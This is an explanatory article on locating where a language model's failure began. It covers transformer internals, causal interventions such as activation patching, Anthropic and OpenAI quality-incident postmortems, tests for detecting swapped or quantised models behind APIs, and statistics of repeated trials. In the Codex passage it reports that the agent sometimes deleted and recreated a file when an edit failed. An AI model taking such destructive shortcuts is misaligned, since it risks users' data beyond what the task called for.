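# Finding where a language model's failure began: what API testing and white-box measurement can each show

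## What does it mean to say that part of a model caused a failure?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. A program picks one piece, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When an assistant gives a wrong answer, the model may have misread the request, formed a bad plan, or carried out a good plan badly, or the software around it may have passed it the wrong text. The repair depends on which of these happened, but the wrong answer often looks the same in every case.

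In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioural study, which compares a model's inputs with its outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the activity and parameters inside it. Behavioural study is fast and needs few resources, but they note that two models with identical input-output behaviour may carry out very different computations.

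Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family on 360 program-generated sentences about animals, like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The correct continuation is "is 1 dog", but some models make a small grammatical mistake and write "are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb. Because the verb comes first, a model that gets it right for the right reason must work out the number before writing it.

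### One token through a transformer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing two kinds of component.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes a weight for every token it can look back to, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the token's own vector. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result. According to Barez and colleagues, heads mainly route and combine information, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve stored facts. In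 the dog sentence, only attention can bring the "5" and the "4" to the final word "there", because the MLP block at "there" has no access to other positions.

Neither kind of component replaces the vector. Each adds to it, so the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last of $L$ layers it equals

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right),$$

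where $h^{(0)}$ is the starting vector and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $l$ added. The sum makes it possible to ask what a single component contributed. It does not make the contributions independent, since every component takes the sum so far as its input, and removing an early term therefore alters later ones.

At the last position the model rescales the final vector, giving $z$, and multiplies it with a stored vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The product $z \cdot u_t$ is the token's score, or logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For the dog sentence the interesting quantity is the gap between two tokens:

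$$\log P(\text{is}) - \log P(\text{are}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{is}} - u_{\text{are}}).$$

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use such gaps because the normalising term in softmax cancels out, so anyone who can see the two probabilities can compute the gap without seeing $z$. If the gap is negative, the model gives the wrong verb a higher probability than the right one, whatever happens afterwards.

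A procedure separate from the network then selects the token. It may take the most probable token every time (greedy selection) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A temperature setting makes the distribution sharper or flatter before the draw, and top-p selection limits the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold, often 0.9 or 0.95. Some systems also permit only tokens that keep the output syntactically valid in a format such as JSON, an option that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists with the others.

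Token selection alone can spoil an answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a 3% chance per token of drawing something implausible. Over 500 tokens, the chance of at least one such draw is $1 - 0.97^{500}$, so the chance of none is about one in four million. A bad token stays in the text, and all later computation takes it as input. But models sometimes correct their mistakes, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, so the 2026 paper's claim that one bad token derails everything after it is too strong.

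The program appends the chosen token to the input, and the model computes the next one. In "are 1 dog", the model therefore produces "1" in a later pass than "are", with "are" already in the input.

### The model and the system around it

Someone typing into an assistant is using a deployed system, which is the model and everything around it. The surrounding parts include a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), routing between models, context management that shortens long conversations, token selection, filters, and tools such as web search. Any of these can cause a bad answer even when the model responds sensibly to what it received. For example, if context management had removed the first sentence about the dogs, "Now there are" would be a good start.

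Most outsiders reach a deployed system through an API, a public interface that accepts text and returns text. Some APIs also return probabilities, though Chlenski and colleagues say they usually provide, at most, log-probabilities for a handful of likely tokens. They had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families from their experiments because those APIs provided no log-probabilities. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. A researcher can then run the model without the surrounding software, keep the token-selection method constant, record the value of every term in the running sum and overwrite any of those values.

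### Stages and components

People who diagnose failures tend to divide a model's work into stages. The first is reading the input, which means turning tokens into a representation of what the user said or asked. The next two are planning, which Sinha and colleagues define as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution, which they define as carrying those steps out. In their example, an agent that books flights might plan to check times, baggage allowance and reviews for each flight, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. The agent could settle on that plan and still get a discount wrong. Sinha and colleagues treat knowledge, such as how to apply a discount, as a separate requirement.

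Within a single sentence, planning has a narrower meaning. Hanna and Ameisen require the model to have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce both that word and earlier words that fit it. In the dogs example, a representation of "1" would cause the model to produce "is" and then "1". Execution covers the remaining steps, including writing out an answer the model has already reached.

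There is evidence that a model can fail at one stage of a task but not at another. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026), a study of messages between language models, scored separately whether the receiving model understood the task and whether its answer passed. The receiver understood the task but failed in 56.4% of cases, and misread it but passed in 1.4%. Misreadings were rare, so those passing cases made up 32% of all misreadings. A test that scores only answers would count them as successes.

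Papers use the word "decoding" in different ways. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) and the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) use it to mean choosing a word from the model's probabilities. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the "decode phase" is everything after the model has processed the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen use "decode" to mean extracting something from a model's internal activity. A "decoding error" could therefore be an error in choosing a token, in generating the answer as a whole or in a researcher's measurement, so "token selection" is the safer name for choosing a token.

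A stage is a function the model performs, while a component is a physical part of the model, such as a layer, an attention head or an MLP block. Training does not assign stages to components, so the two may not match. One of the better matches is for a very early stage, which joins the fragments of a split word into one unit. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found, across twelve models, that a few attention heads and the MLP block in layer 1 begin this work and that it is concentrated in the first 6–30% of layers. Even for this stage, the location is a range that shifts with how a model encodes word order. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes four stages common to all transformer language models, with the caveat that their boundaries are fuzzy and that several can run at once.

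At a finer scale, a model's components and concepts do not match one to one. Barez and colleagues describe single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, and they warn that a model may encode one concept, such as refusing a request, across many layers and components. Showing that layer 20 failed therefore does not show that planning failed, unless there is also evidence that layer 20 was doing the planning on that input.

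### Cause as intervention

A part of a model caused a failure if changing that part alone would have prevented it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces this idea to David Hume in 1748 and to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an event depends on a cause if it would have occurred with the cause but not without it.

Correlation is a weaker relation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate three questions, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to the dogs, they run as follows:

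- Across many sentences, does some internal activity $h$ go together with the wrong verb? This compares $p(y \mid h)$ with $p(y)$, where $y$ is the verb.
- Does overwriting that activity change how often the wrong verb appears? This concerns $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where $do$ marks a value that the experimenter has imposed.
- On this particular sentence, would overwriting it have produced "is"?

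Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. Activity in a middle layer might perfectly predict the wrong verb because something earlier causes both, in which case changing that activity would not change the verb. Published work often blurs this difference. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported.

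Hanna and Ameisen tested whether information that can be read from a model's internal activity also determines its output. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input, to predict the animal from the activity at the end of the prompt. For Meta's Llama-3 8B, the probe did fairly well at choosing among four animals, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then overwrote all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. This suggests that the activity at that position mostly did not determine the animal, even though it could be used to predict it, but other positions may have carried the same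 information, which this test would miss. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses "planning-compatible" for what a probe can detect and "causally active" for what an intervention has confirmed.

The definition of a cause given above applies to the third question, which concerns one sentence and one run. Joshi and colleagues consider such causal claims largely unverifiable unless one specifies what stays fixed, whereas Mueller regards counterfactuals as easy to obtain in neural networks because the experimenter controls the entire computation. One can indeed repeat a run exactly with a single value altered, but it remains open which alteration counts as "changing that part". Overwriting the whole final vector with one that favours "is" would prevent the error on every sentence without explaining it. Researchers therefore often take the replacement values from a nearly identical input that calls for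 the other answer. In Mueller's example, the inputs are "The manager" and "The managers", and a technique called activation patching copies one component's activity from one run into the other to test whether the verb changes to match.

The word "alone" also needs care. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind such causal claims, points out that patching supports the usual conclusion only if the change does not activate a previously dormant parallel pathway and the chosen components account for all the pathways that matter.

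A part of a model is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if its activity is enough to produce the behaviour. Saying that changing a part would have prevented a failure means that the part was necessary, but testing only for necessity can miss real causes. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Neither throw was necessary, because the bottle would have broken without it. Similarly, if two attention heads each pushed a model hard enough towards a mistaken "are" to cause the error alone, switching them off one at a time would make both look harmless. In a related case that does occur in language models, "backup" heads take over a job after a researcher disables the heads that normally do it. When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had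 yet demonstrated full redundancy between simultaneous causes in large models, and he thought contributions usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect. He recommends testing in both directions, by suppressing a part where it is active and injecting its activity where it is absent, and also changing parts in combination.

Tests of sufficiency have the opposite weakness. If injecting some activity changes the verb, the experimenter has found one way to control the verb, but the model may normally use another.

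Finding where a failure began is harder still, because it means following causes back along a chain, and an early link may not be a cause of the final result. Mueller recalls the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down, ducks, and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but nobody would say the boulder saved the hiker. Similarly, a misread digit might change a model's plan, and that plan might lead to the wrong verb, even though the model would have produced the same verb by another route if it had read the digit correctly. To find out whether the misreading caused the wrong verb, researchers therefore have to correct the digit and see whether the verb changes, not just check each link.

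### Three explanations for one wrong verb

For "Now there are 1 dog", at least three accounts are open.

The model may have misinterpreted "4 left", which in English can mean that four dogs remained, and "are" is the right verb for four. Or it may have interpreted both numbers correctly but not yet computed "1" when it had to choose a verb, and defaulted to "are", which fits every possible answer in the test except 1. Or it may have computed "1" but not used it, because nothing linked the number strongly enough to the choice between "is" and "are". A fourth possibility is that random sampling picked "are" even though "is" scored higher, but the logits can rule this out by showing that "are" scored higher.

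The correct "1" in the output is only weak evidence against a misreading. The model produced it in a later pass, so it could have gone wrong at "there" and recovered one token later. We also can't tell from the "1" whether the model had worked out the number in time for the verb.

The accounts differ in which interventions should correct the verb. If the model misread the numbers, correcting its representation of them should change "are" to "is". If it had not worked out "1", supplying "1" before the verb should do the same. However, adding "1" might also correct the verb in a model that already represented the number too weakly to affect its choice. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to measure whether the model represented "1" before the intervention.

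## When a model fails behind an API, is the model at fault?

Measuring whether a model represented "1" requires access to its internal activity. Someone who sends the dog sentence through an API sees only what a deployed system returned, and several parts of that system can spoil an answer while the model's parameters, or weights, stay exactly as they were. Roughly in the order in which a request meets them, they are:

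- the product's system prompt and its default settings, such as how long the model reasons;
- context management;
- the router, which chooses a model and a server;
- the hardware, the numerical precision, and the compiler that translates the model's operations into machine instructions;
- token selection, including any constraint on the output format;
- tools, and the code that turns the model's output into actions.

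Anthropic and OpenAI have both investigated complaints about declining quality, and between them they found problems in every item on this list.

### Three changes that looked like one decline

From early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work was getting worse. On 23 April the company published its findings in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It blamed three changes to the product and reported that the API had worked normally throughout.

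On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model reasons in text before it answers. More reasoning generally gives better answers, but at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the interface seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort slightly lowered quality and saved a lot of time. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. The model had been working as it normally does at medium effort, and no software had malfunctioned.

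The second change, on 26 March, did contain a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model still has its reasons for past edits. A cache of recently processed input makes successive requests cheaper, but its entries expire when a session is idle. Anthropic's engineers meant the program to drop the old reasoning once after an hour's pause, when the cache would be empty anyway. Instead it dropped the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning was lost. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Each of these requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

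The model may have planned well before the software deleted its plan, but to a user this would have looked like an agent that plans badly. The trigger was not rare in ordinary use. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, had 11 idle sessions open when the findings came out and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

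The last change came on 16 April, when Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Anthropic had tested internally for several weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line in place, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. Testing the prompt with and without the line is an intervention in the sense used above, and the result is good evidence that the line mattered, though Anthropic did not report how many tasks or repetitions the 3% was based on.

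The dates explain why users disagreed about what was wrong. Between 26 March and 7 April, someone on the default settings who left sessions idle had both of the earlier problems. Someone who had manually chosen high effort and never left a session idle for an hour would have noticed nothing until 16 April. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was in force. Together, the complaints looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

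The company's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first either. Some employees were using builds that differed from the public one. The caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and ordinary evaluations start fresh sessions. Two unrelated experiments also interfered, and one of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The faulty code had passed human and automated review as well as unit and end-to-end tests, and the company took more than a week to confirm the cause.

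Small effects are also hard to detect with few tasks. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. It reports that a change in the pass rate must reach about 13.8% to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, 4.8% with 350 and 2.3% with 1,400. The length limit was in force for four days, enough time for the tracker to run about 200 tasks. If the 3% means percentage points, the tracker would probably have missed the effect.

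### What one user's logs could show

A heavy user had already looked for the cause from outside. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) posted Claude's analysis of 6,852 of the user's session logs from 30 January to 1 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits an audit with the same totals to Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev describes as a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD.

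In the logs, the model read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, but 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The analysis attributed these changes to thinking redaction, which removed the text of the model's reasoning from the logs in stages between 5 and 12 March.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that redaction hides the reasoning but doesn't change how much the model reasons. The analysis contains evidence for this. It estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block, which had correlated at 0.971 with length while the text was visible. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 560 in the first days of March, before redaction began, and was about 600 once redaction was complete.

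The three changes that Anthropic later identified do not fit the timing well either. The model was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week beginning 16 February and 3.2 in the week beginning 23 February, before the first of those changes, although InfoQ considers the symptoms closely aligned with them. Cherny pointed to Claude Code's earlier switch to adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long it reasons. That switch came on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6, so the "before" and "after" periods in the logs may partly reflect different models. The user also went from running one to three simultaneous sessions in February to running five to ten or more in early March. The 6.2% baseline rests on only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the later period.

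The most suggestive evidence about adaptive thinking came from inside the company, in a later comment by bcherny on five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. The turns in which the model had invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This correlation rests on a few turns. Forcing a fixed amount of reasoning, as bcherny suggested, would test it. Of two users who tried this, one reported a huge improvement and the other got similarly poor results.

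Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that its postmortem had documented the causes in full, but the three changes it describes do not include adaptive thinking. If skipped reasoning did cause the invented details, it would be hard to say whether the model or the product was at fault, because the model skipped the reasoning and the product allowed it to. Changing either might have prevented the failure.

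### Faults in the servers

A direct API call would have avoided all three problems of spring 2026, but not those of August and September 2025, which were in the servers that run the model. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the API among the affected services, along with Claude Code and the claude.ai website.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) also identifies three causes. From 5 August, the router sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this much worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the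 same server as the first, so some people got a long run of bad answers while others sending similar requests got none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt the probabilities themselves. Tokens that should have been very unlikely occasionally got a high probability, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and syntax errors appeared in code. This kind of fault weakens the logit check from the previous section, which could show whether "are" had really scored higher than "is" in the dog sentence. If the server corrupted the scores, an API that returned them would make a sound model appear to prefer the wrong verb.

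The remaining fault was in token selection. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the TPU's processors work natively in 32 bits, and the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, different operations could identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was excluded from selection. Anthropic added a workaround for one symptom of this in December 2024. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. That exposed a second problem, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The failures depended on which operations ran before or after the method,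 and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults as well. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company attributes this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, which means a test that scores only the final answer can miss a fault. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

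In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that OpenAI's investigation of its programming agent, Codex, found no single large fault. Evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which the team then removed. The team also confirmed that performance fell each time Codex compacted a long session by replacing the conversation with a summary, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. When the model failed to apply an edit with its file-editing tool, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could go wrong if interrupted halfway. The team also found two extra newline characters around the tool descriptions, but concluded that these made no difference.

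One of the Codex faults resembles one of Anthropic's. A bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens the model may choose, made Codex switch languages mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Claude's stray Thai and Chinese characters came from a misconfigured chip server. An outsider who saw only the text could not have distinguished these two causes from each other or from a model that had learned to mix languages. OpenAI's engineers could do so because they were able to trace a reported conversation through their systems to the hardware that had processed it.

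### Detecting a swapped or compressed model

The answers may also come from a different model than the user thinks, sometimes by design. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code hands some subtasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and that this is visible only in the detailed logs. Companies that host open-weight models for others may also be tempted to save money by quantising the model, which means storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16.

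Simple methods do badly at detecting this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their own 8-bit versions. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about what guessing would give (50%). In earlier work, the same type of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one series with about 80%. Asking the model what it is does not help either. Models could often name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of questions about size or compression got a reliable answer, and a line in the system prompt could make most models claim to be something else.

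Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a more sensitive method for cases where the tester has a trustworthy copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, they take one answer from the API and $m = 100$ answers from the local copy. They score every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its words lie, using the average logarithm of the rank. Then they compute where the API's score falls among the local ones:

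$$r_i = \frac{b_i + U_i\,t_i}{m}.$$

For prompt $i$, $b_i$ is the number of local answers that scored lower than the API's answer, $t_i$ is the number that scored the same, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API runs the same model with the same settings, $r_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the values bunch up, the two systems differ. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold so that two identical systems would fail the test 5% of the time.

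The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that diverted anywhere from none to all of its requests to the compressed model, and averaged the power over that range. A test that produces only false alarms scores about 0.05 on this scale. The table compares the rank test with an older test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the two sets of answers character by character.

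| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, MMD | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The tests often detected 4-bit compression, but their power depended on the prompts. For 4-bit Gemma, it fell from 0.392 on ordinary conversations to 0.136 on programming tasks. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test detected compression no more often than it raised false alarms. Cai and colleagues found much the same with MMD on smaller models, where power stayed below 0.2 even when every answer came from the 8-bit version.

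Failing to detect compression is weak evidence that it is harmless. Zhu and colleagues cut every answer off at 30 tokens, and a difference too small to detect at that length could still change the outcome of a task that runs to thousands of tokens. Cai and colleagues say token probabilities would give a stronger test, but four of the eleven providers they surveyed in March 2025 didn't return them.

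Zhu and colleagues also tested live services. As a control, they ran the same Llama model on a different graphics chip, and the rank test reported a difference in 9.4% of trials. The figure was 96.2% for the provider Nebius and 98.8% for Novita. These services clearly differed from the reference copy, but the test cannot show whether compression, a different prompt format or some other setting was responsible. A test can also detect a difference that hardly matters. MMD flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the figure to 21.1%.

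### Checks an outsider can make

Someone who gets a bad answer through an API can hold parts of the system constant and check whether the failure persists, though they can't trace the request to a particular machine. Each comparison needs repeated trials because output can vary even at temperature zero.

The easiest check is to fix and record the exact model and program version, and to set every option explicitly instead of relying on defaults. If a task fails in a program's new release but not in the old one, on the same day and with the same model, the model's weights are not the cause. OpenAI ran this comparison on every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards and found no decline. A Claude Code user who had set the effort to high would not have been affected by the new default in March 2026. Fixing versions does not rule out changes on the provider's servers, however,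 and the faults of August 2025 could occur without any change on the user's side.

Sending the same input straight to the API removes the product around the model. If the failure persists, the product's system prompt, defaults and context management were not necessary for it. If it disappears, the product is the most likely cause. The user has to be careful about what counts as the same input. Someone who pasted the complete history of a stale Claude Code session into an API call, including the reasoning, would have undone the caching bug without noticing. To find the responsible part, the user can add the product's parts back one at a time, much as Anthropic's engineers removed the lines of the system prompt. A direct call still depends on the provider's routing, hardware, compiler and token selection.

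Comparing providers can rule those out. If an open-weight model fails with one host and works with the others, the fault is probably in that host's set-up. If it fails everywhere, the weights are a likelier cause, but the hosts may share a mistake, and the results for Nebius and Novita show that two services can both differ from the reference. Some closed models allow a similar comparison. When 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were being misrouted on Anthropic's own service, the peak on Amazon's Bedrock was 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Neither platform had the other two faults. A user whose failing prompts worked on either platform would have had good reason to suspect Anthropic's servers rather than the model.

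Running a local copy at full precision removes the provider altogether. The user then controls the prompt format, the precision and the token selection, and can confirm that the model receives exactly the intended tokens. If the copy fails as often as the API does, the provider's software isn't needed to explain the failure, and the remaining possible causes are the weights, the input and the user's own software. Zhu and colleagues' control found only a small difference between graphics chips, which suggests that hardware alone will seldom account for much. Users can't run a local copy of a closed model such as Claude, so even a failure that recurs on every platform might come from something the provider has built into all of them.

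## What does it show if a model fails the same way every time?

Comparing an API with a local copy means comparing how often each one fails, and a few trials give only a rough idea of that. Suppose someone sends the same prompt ten times and gets ten failures. The failure rate $f$ need not be 100%, since a system that fails 90% of the time would fail all ten trials about a third of the time. To get a lower limit, one can look for the rate at which ten straight failures would have only a 5% chance:

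$$f^{10} = 0.05, \qquad f = 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74.$$

Ten failures in ten trials show that the failure rate is above about 74%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. By the same method, three failures in three trials show only that it is above about 37%, and thirty trials without a failure show that it is below about 10%. The failure that prompted the testing should not count as one of the ten, because without it there would have been no test.

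### When ten requests are not ten trials

These bounds assume that the trials are independent, so that at a given failure rate, the result of one trial doesn't affect the probability that the next one fails. Trials run through an API can violate this assumption in several ways.

If software stores a model's complete answer and returns it when the same request is repeated, ten requests count as only one trial. Caching only the processed input, as Claude Code does, doesn't cause this problem because the model still generates a new answer. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated every experiment 30 times and stored API responses to reduce costs, so their software has to distinguish new outputs from reused ones.

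With "sticky" routing, which Anthropic used in 2025, requests sent in quick succession may all reach the same faulty server. If ten requests reach only two servers, and the result depends entirely on the server, they count as two trials, and the lower bound on the failure rate falls from 74% to 22%. Spreading the requests over several hours and separate sessions helps.

The provider may also update the system partway through the trials without announcing it. A prompt that failed ten times before the update and passed ten times after it has an overall failure rate of 50%, which describes neither version. Anyone who records the time of each trial can at least see when the failures stopped.

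### Two systems with the same score

Repeated trials can also reveal differences that an average hides. For example, two systems could each be right half the time on the same ten items, even though one always passes the same five and fails the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of passing each item.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these cases with the law of total variance. Let $Y$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let $p_x$ be the pass rate on item $x$. Then

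$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x(p_x)}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x[p_x(1-p_x)]}_{\text{within items}}.$$

| | Always the same five | Coin toss on every item |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance between items | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance within items | 0 | 0.25 |
| Chance of passing eight runs in a row, averaged over items | 0.5 | 0.004 |

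Retrying a failed item will sometimes work if the system passes or fails by coin toss, but never if it gets the same result on that item every time. A user can rely completely on a system with consistent results for any item it passes.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn the within-item variance into a score called outcome consistency. It is the average of $(2p_x - 1)^2$ over all tasks, which equals 1 minus four times the within-item variance, so the steady system scores 1 and the coin toss 0. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and found low consistency throughout. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The true values are probably a little lower than reported, because five runs can't split evenly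 between successes and failures, so even the coin toss would score 0.2 on average.

Real systems fall between the extremes. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 programming sessions, each with a simulated user. In 15 sessions the result passed the automatic checks every time, and in one it never did. The other 16 were mixed:

| Passes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
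|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

If every session had had the same 72.5% chance of passing, only about six would have passed all five runs. Based on the counts, roughly 64% of the variance was within sessions. Yet the overall quality index, which combines these checks with five scores from an AI judge, hardly changed from run to run, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The index alone would not have shown that half the sessions passed some runs and failed others.

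*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) reports results that varied less between runs. A system that writes and runs data-processing code answered 100 database questions three times with each of three models. In three runs, a question with pass rate $p$ has both passes and failures with probability $3p(1-p)$, so a third of the share of questions with mixed results estimates the variance within questions. The last column shows the estimated fraction of the total variance that was within questions.

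| Model | Always passed | Always failed | Mixed | Variance within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 | 28 | 7 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 49 | 29 | 22 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 41 | 21 | 28% |

Three failures are weak evidence about any single question, but together the Sonnet results suggest that most of its 28 persistent failures really are persistent. If those questions typically failed 80% of the time, about as many questions would have given mixed results as failed every time, but only seven gave mixed results.

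Potatmitis and colleagues tested a wider range, with ten reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model, such as having it search among partial solutions), 12 models and six benchmarks. After they accounted for the benchmark, the system, the item and how each system did on each item, about a quarter of the variance remained. Most of that must come from the same system getting different results on the same item. Whether an entire run went well or badly explained only about 1%. Even so, on one benchmark the best strategy outscored its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so a single run of each would fairly often have ranked them incorrectly.

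More runs reduce only the within-item part. With $N$ items and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right).$$

Repeating one failing prompt a thousand times measures the failure rate precisely for that prompt only. Finding out whether a model fails at a kind of task requires testing more tasks of that kind. To find out whether a change to a system helps, Wang recommends testing both versions on the same items and averaging over runs. If each version were run once on a separate set of 164 problems, the size of the HumanEval programming benchmark, a difference would need to be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Using the same problems for both versions and averaging over runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

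### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a program always selects the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the answers often differ.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting the two large numbers first leaves 0.1. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers, and the chip divides that work differently depending on how many requests it is processing together, so the results can vary with batch size. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which no user can see or control. A server that receives exactly the same batch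 again produces exactly the same numbers. Thinking Machines found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, a popular explanation for the variation, plays no part when a model generates text in the usual way.

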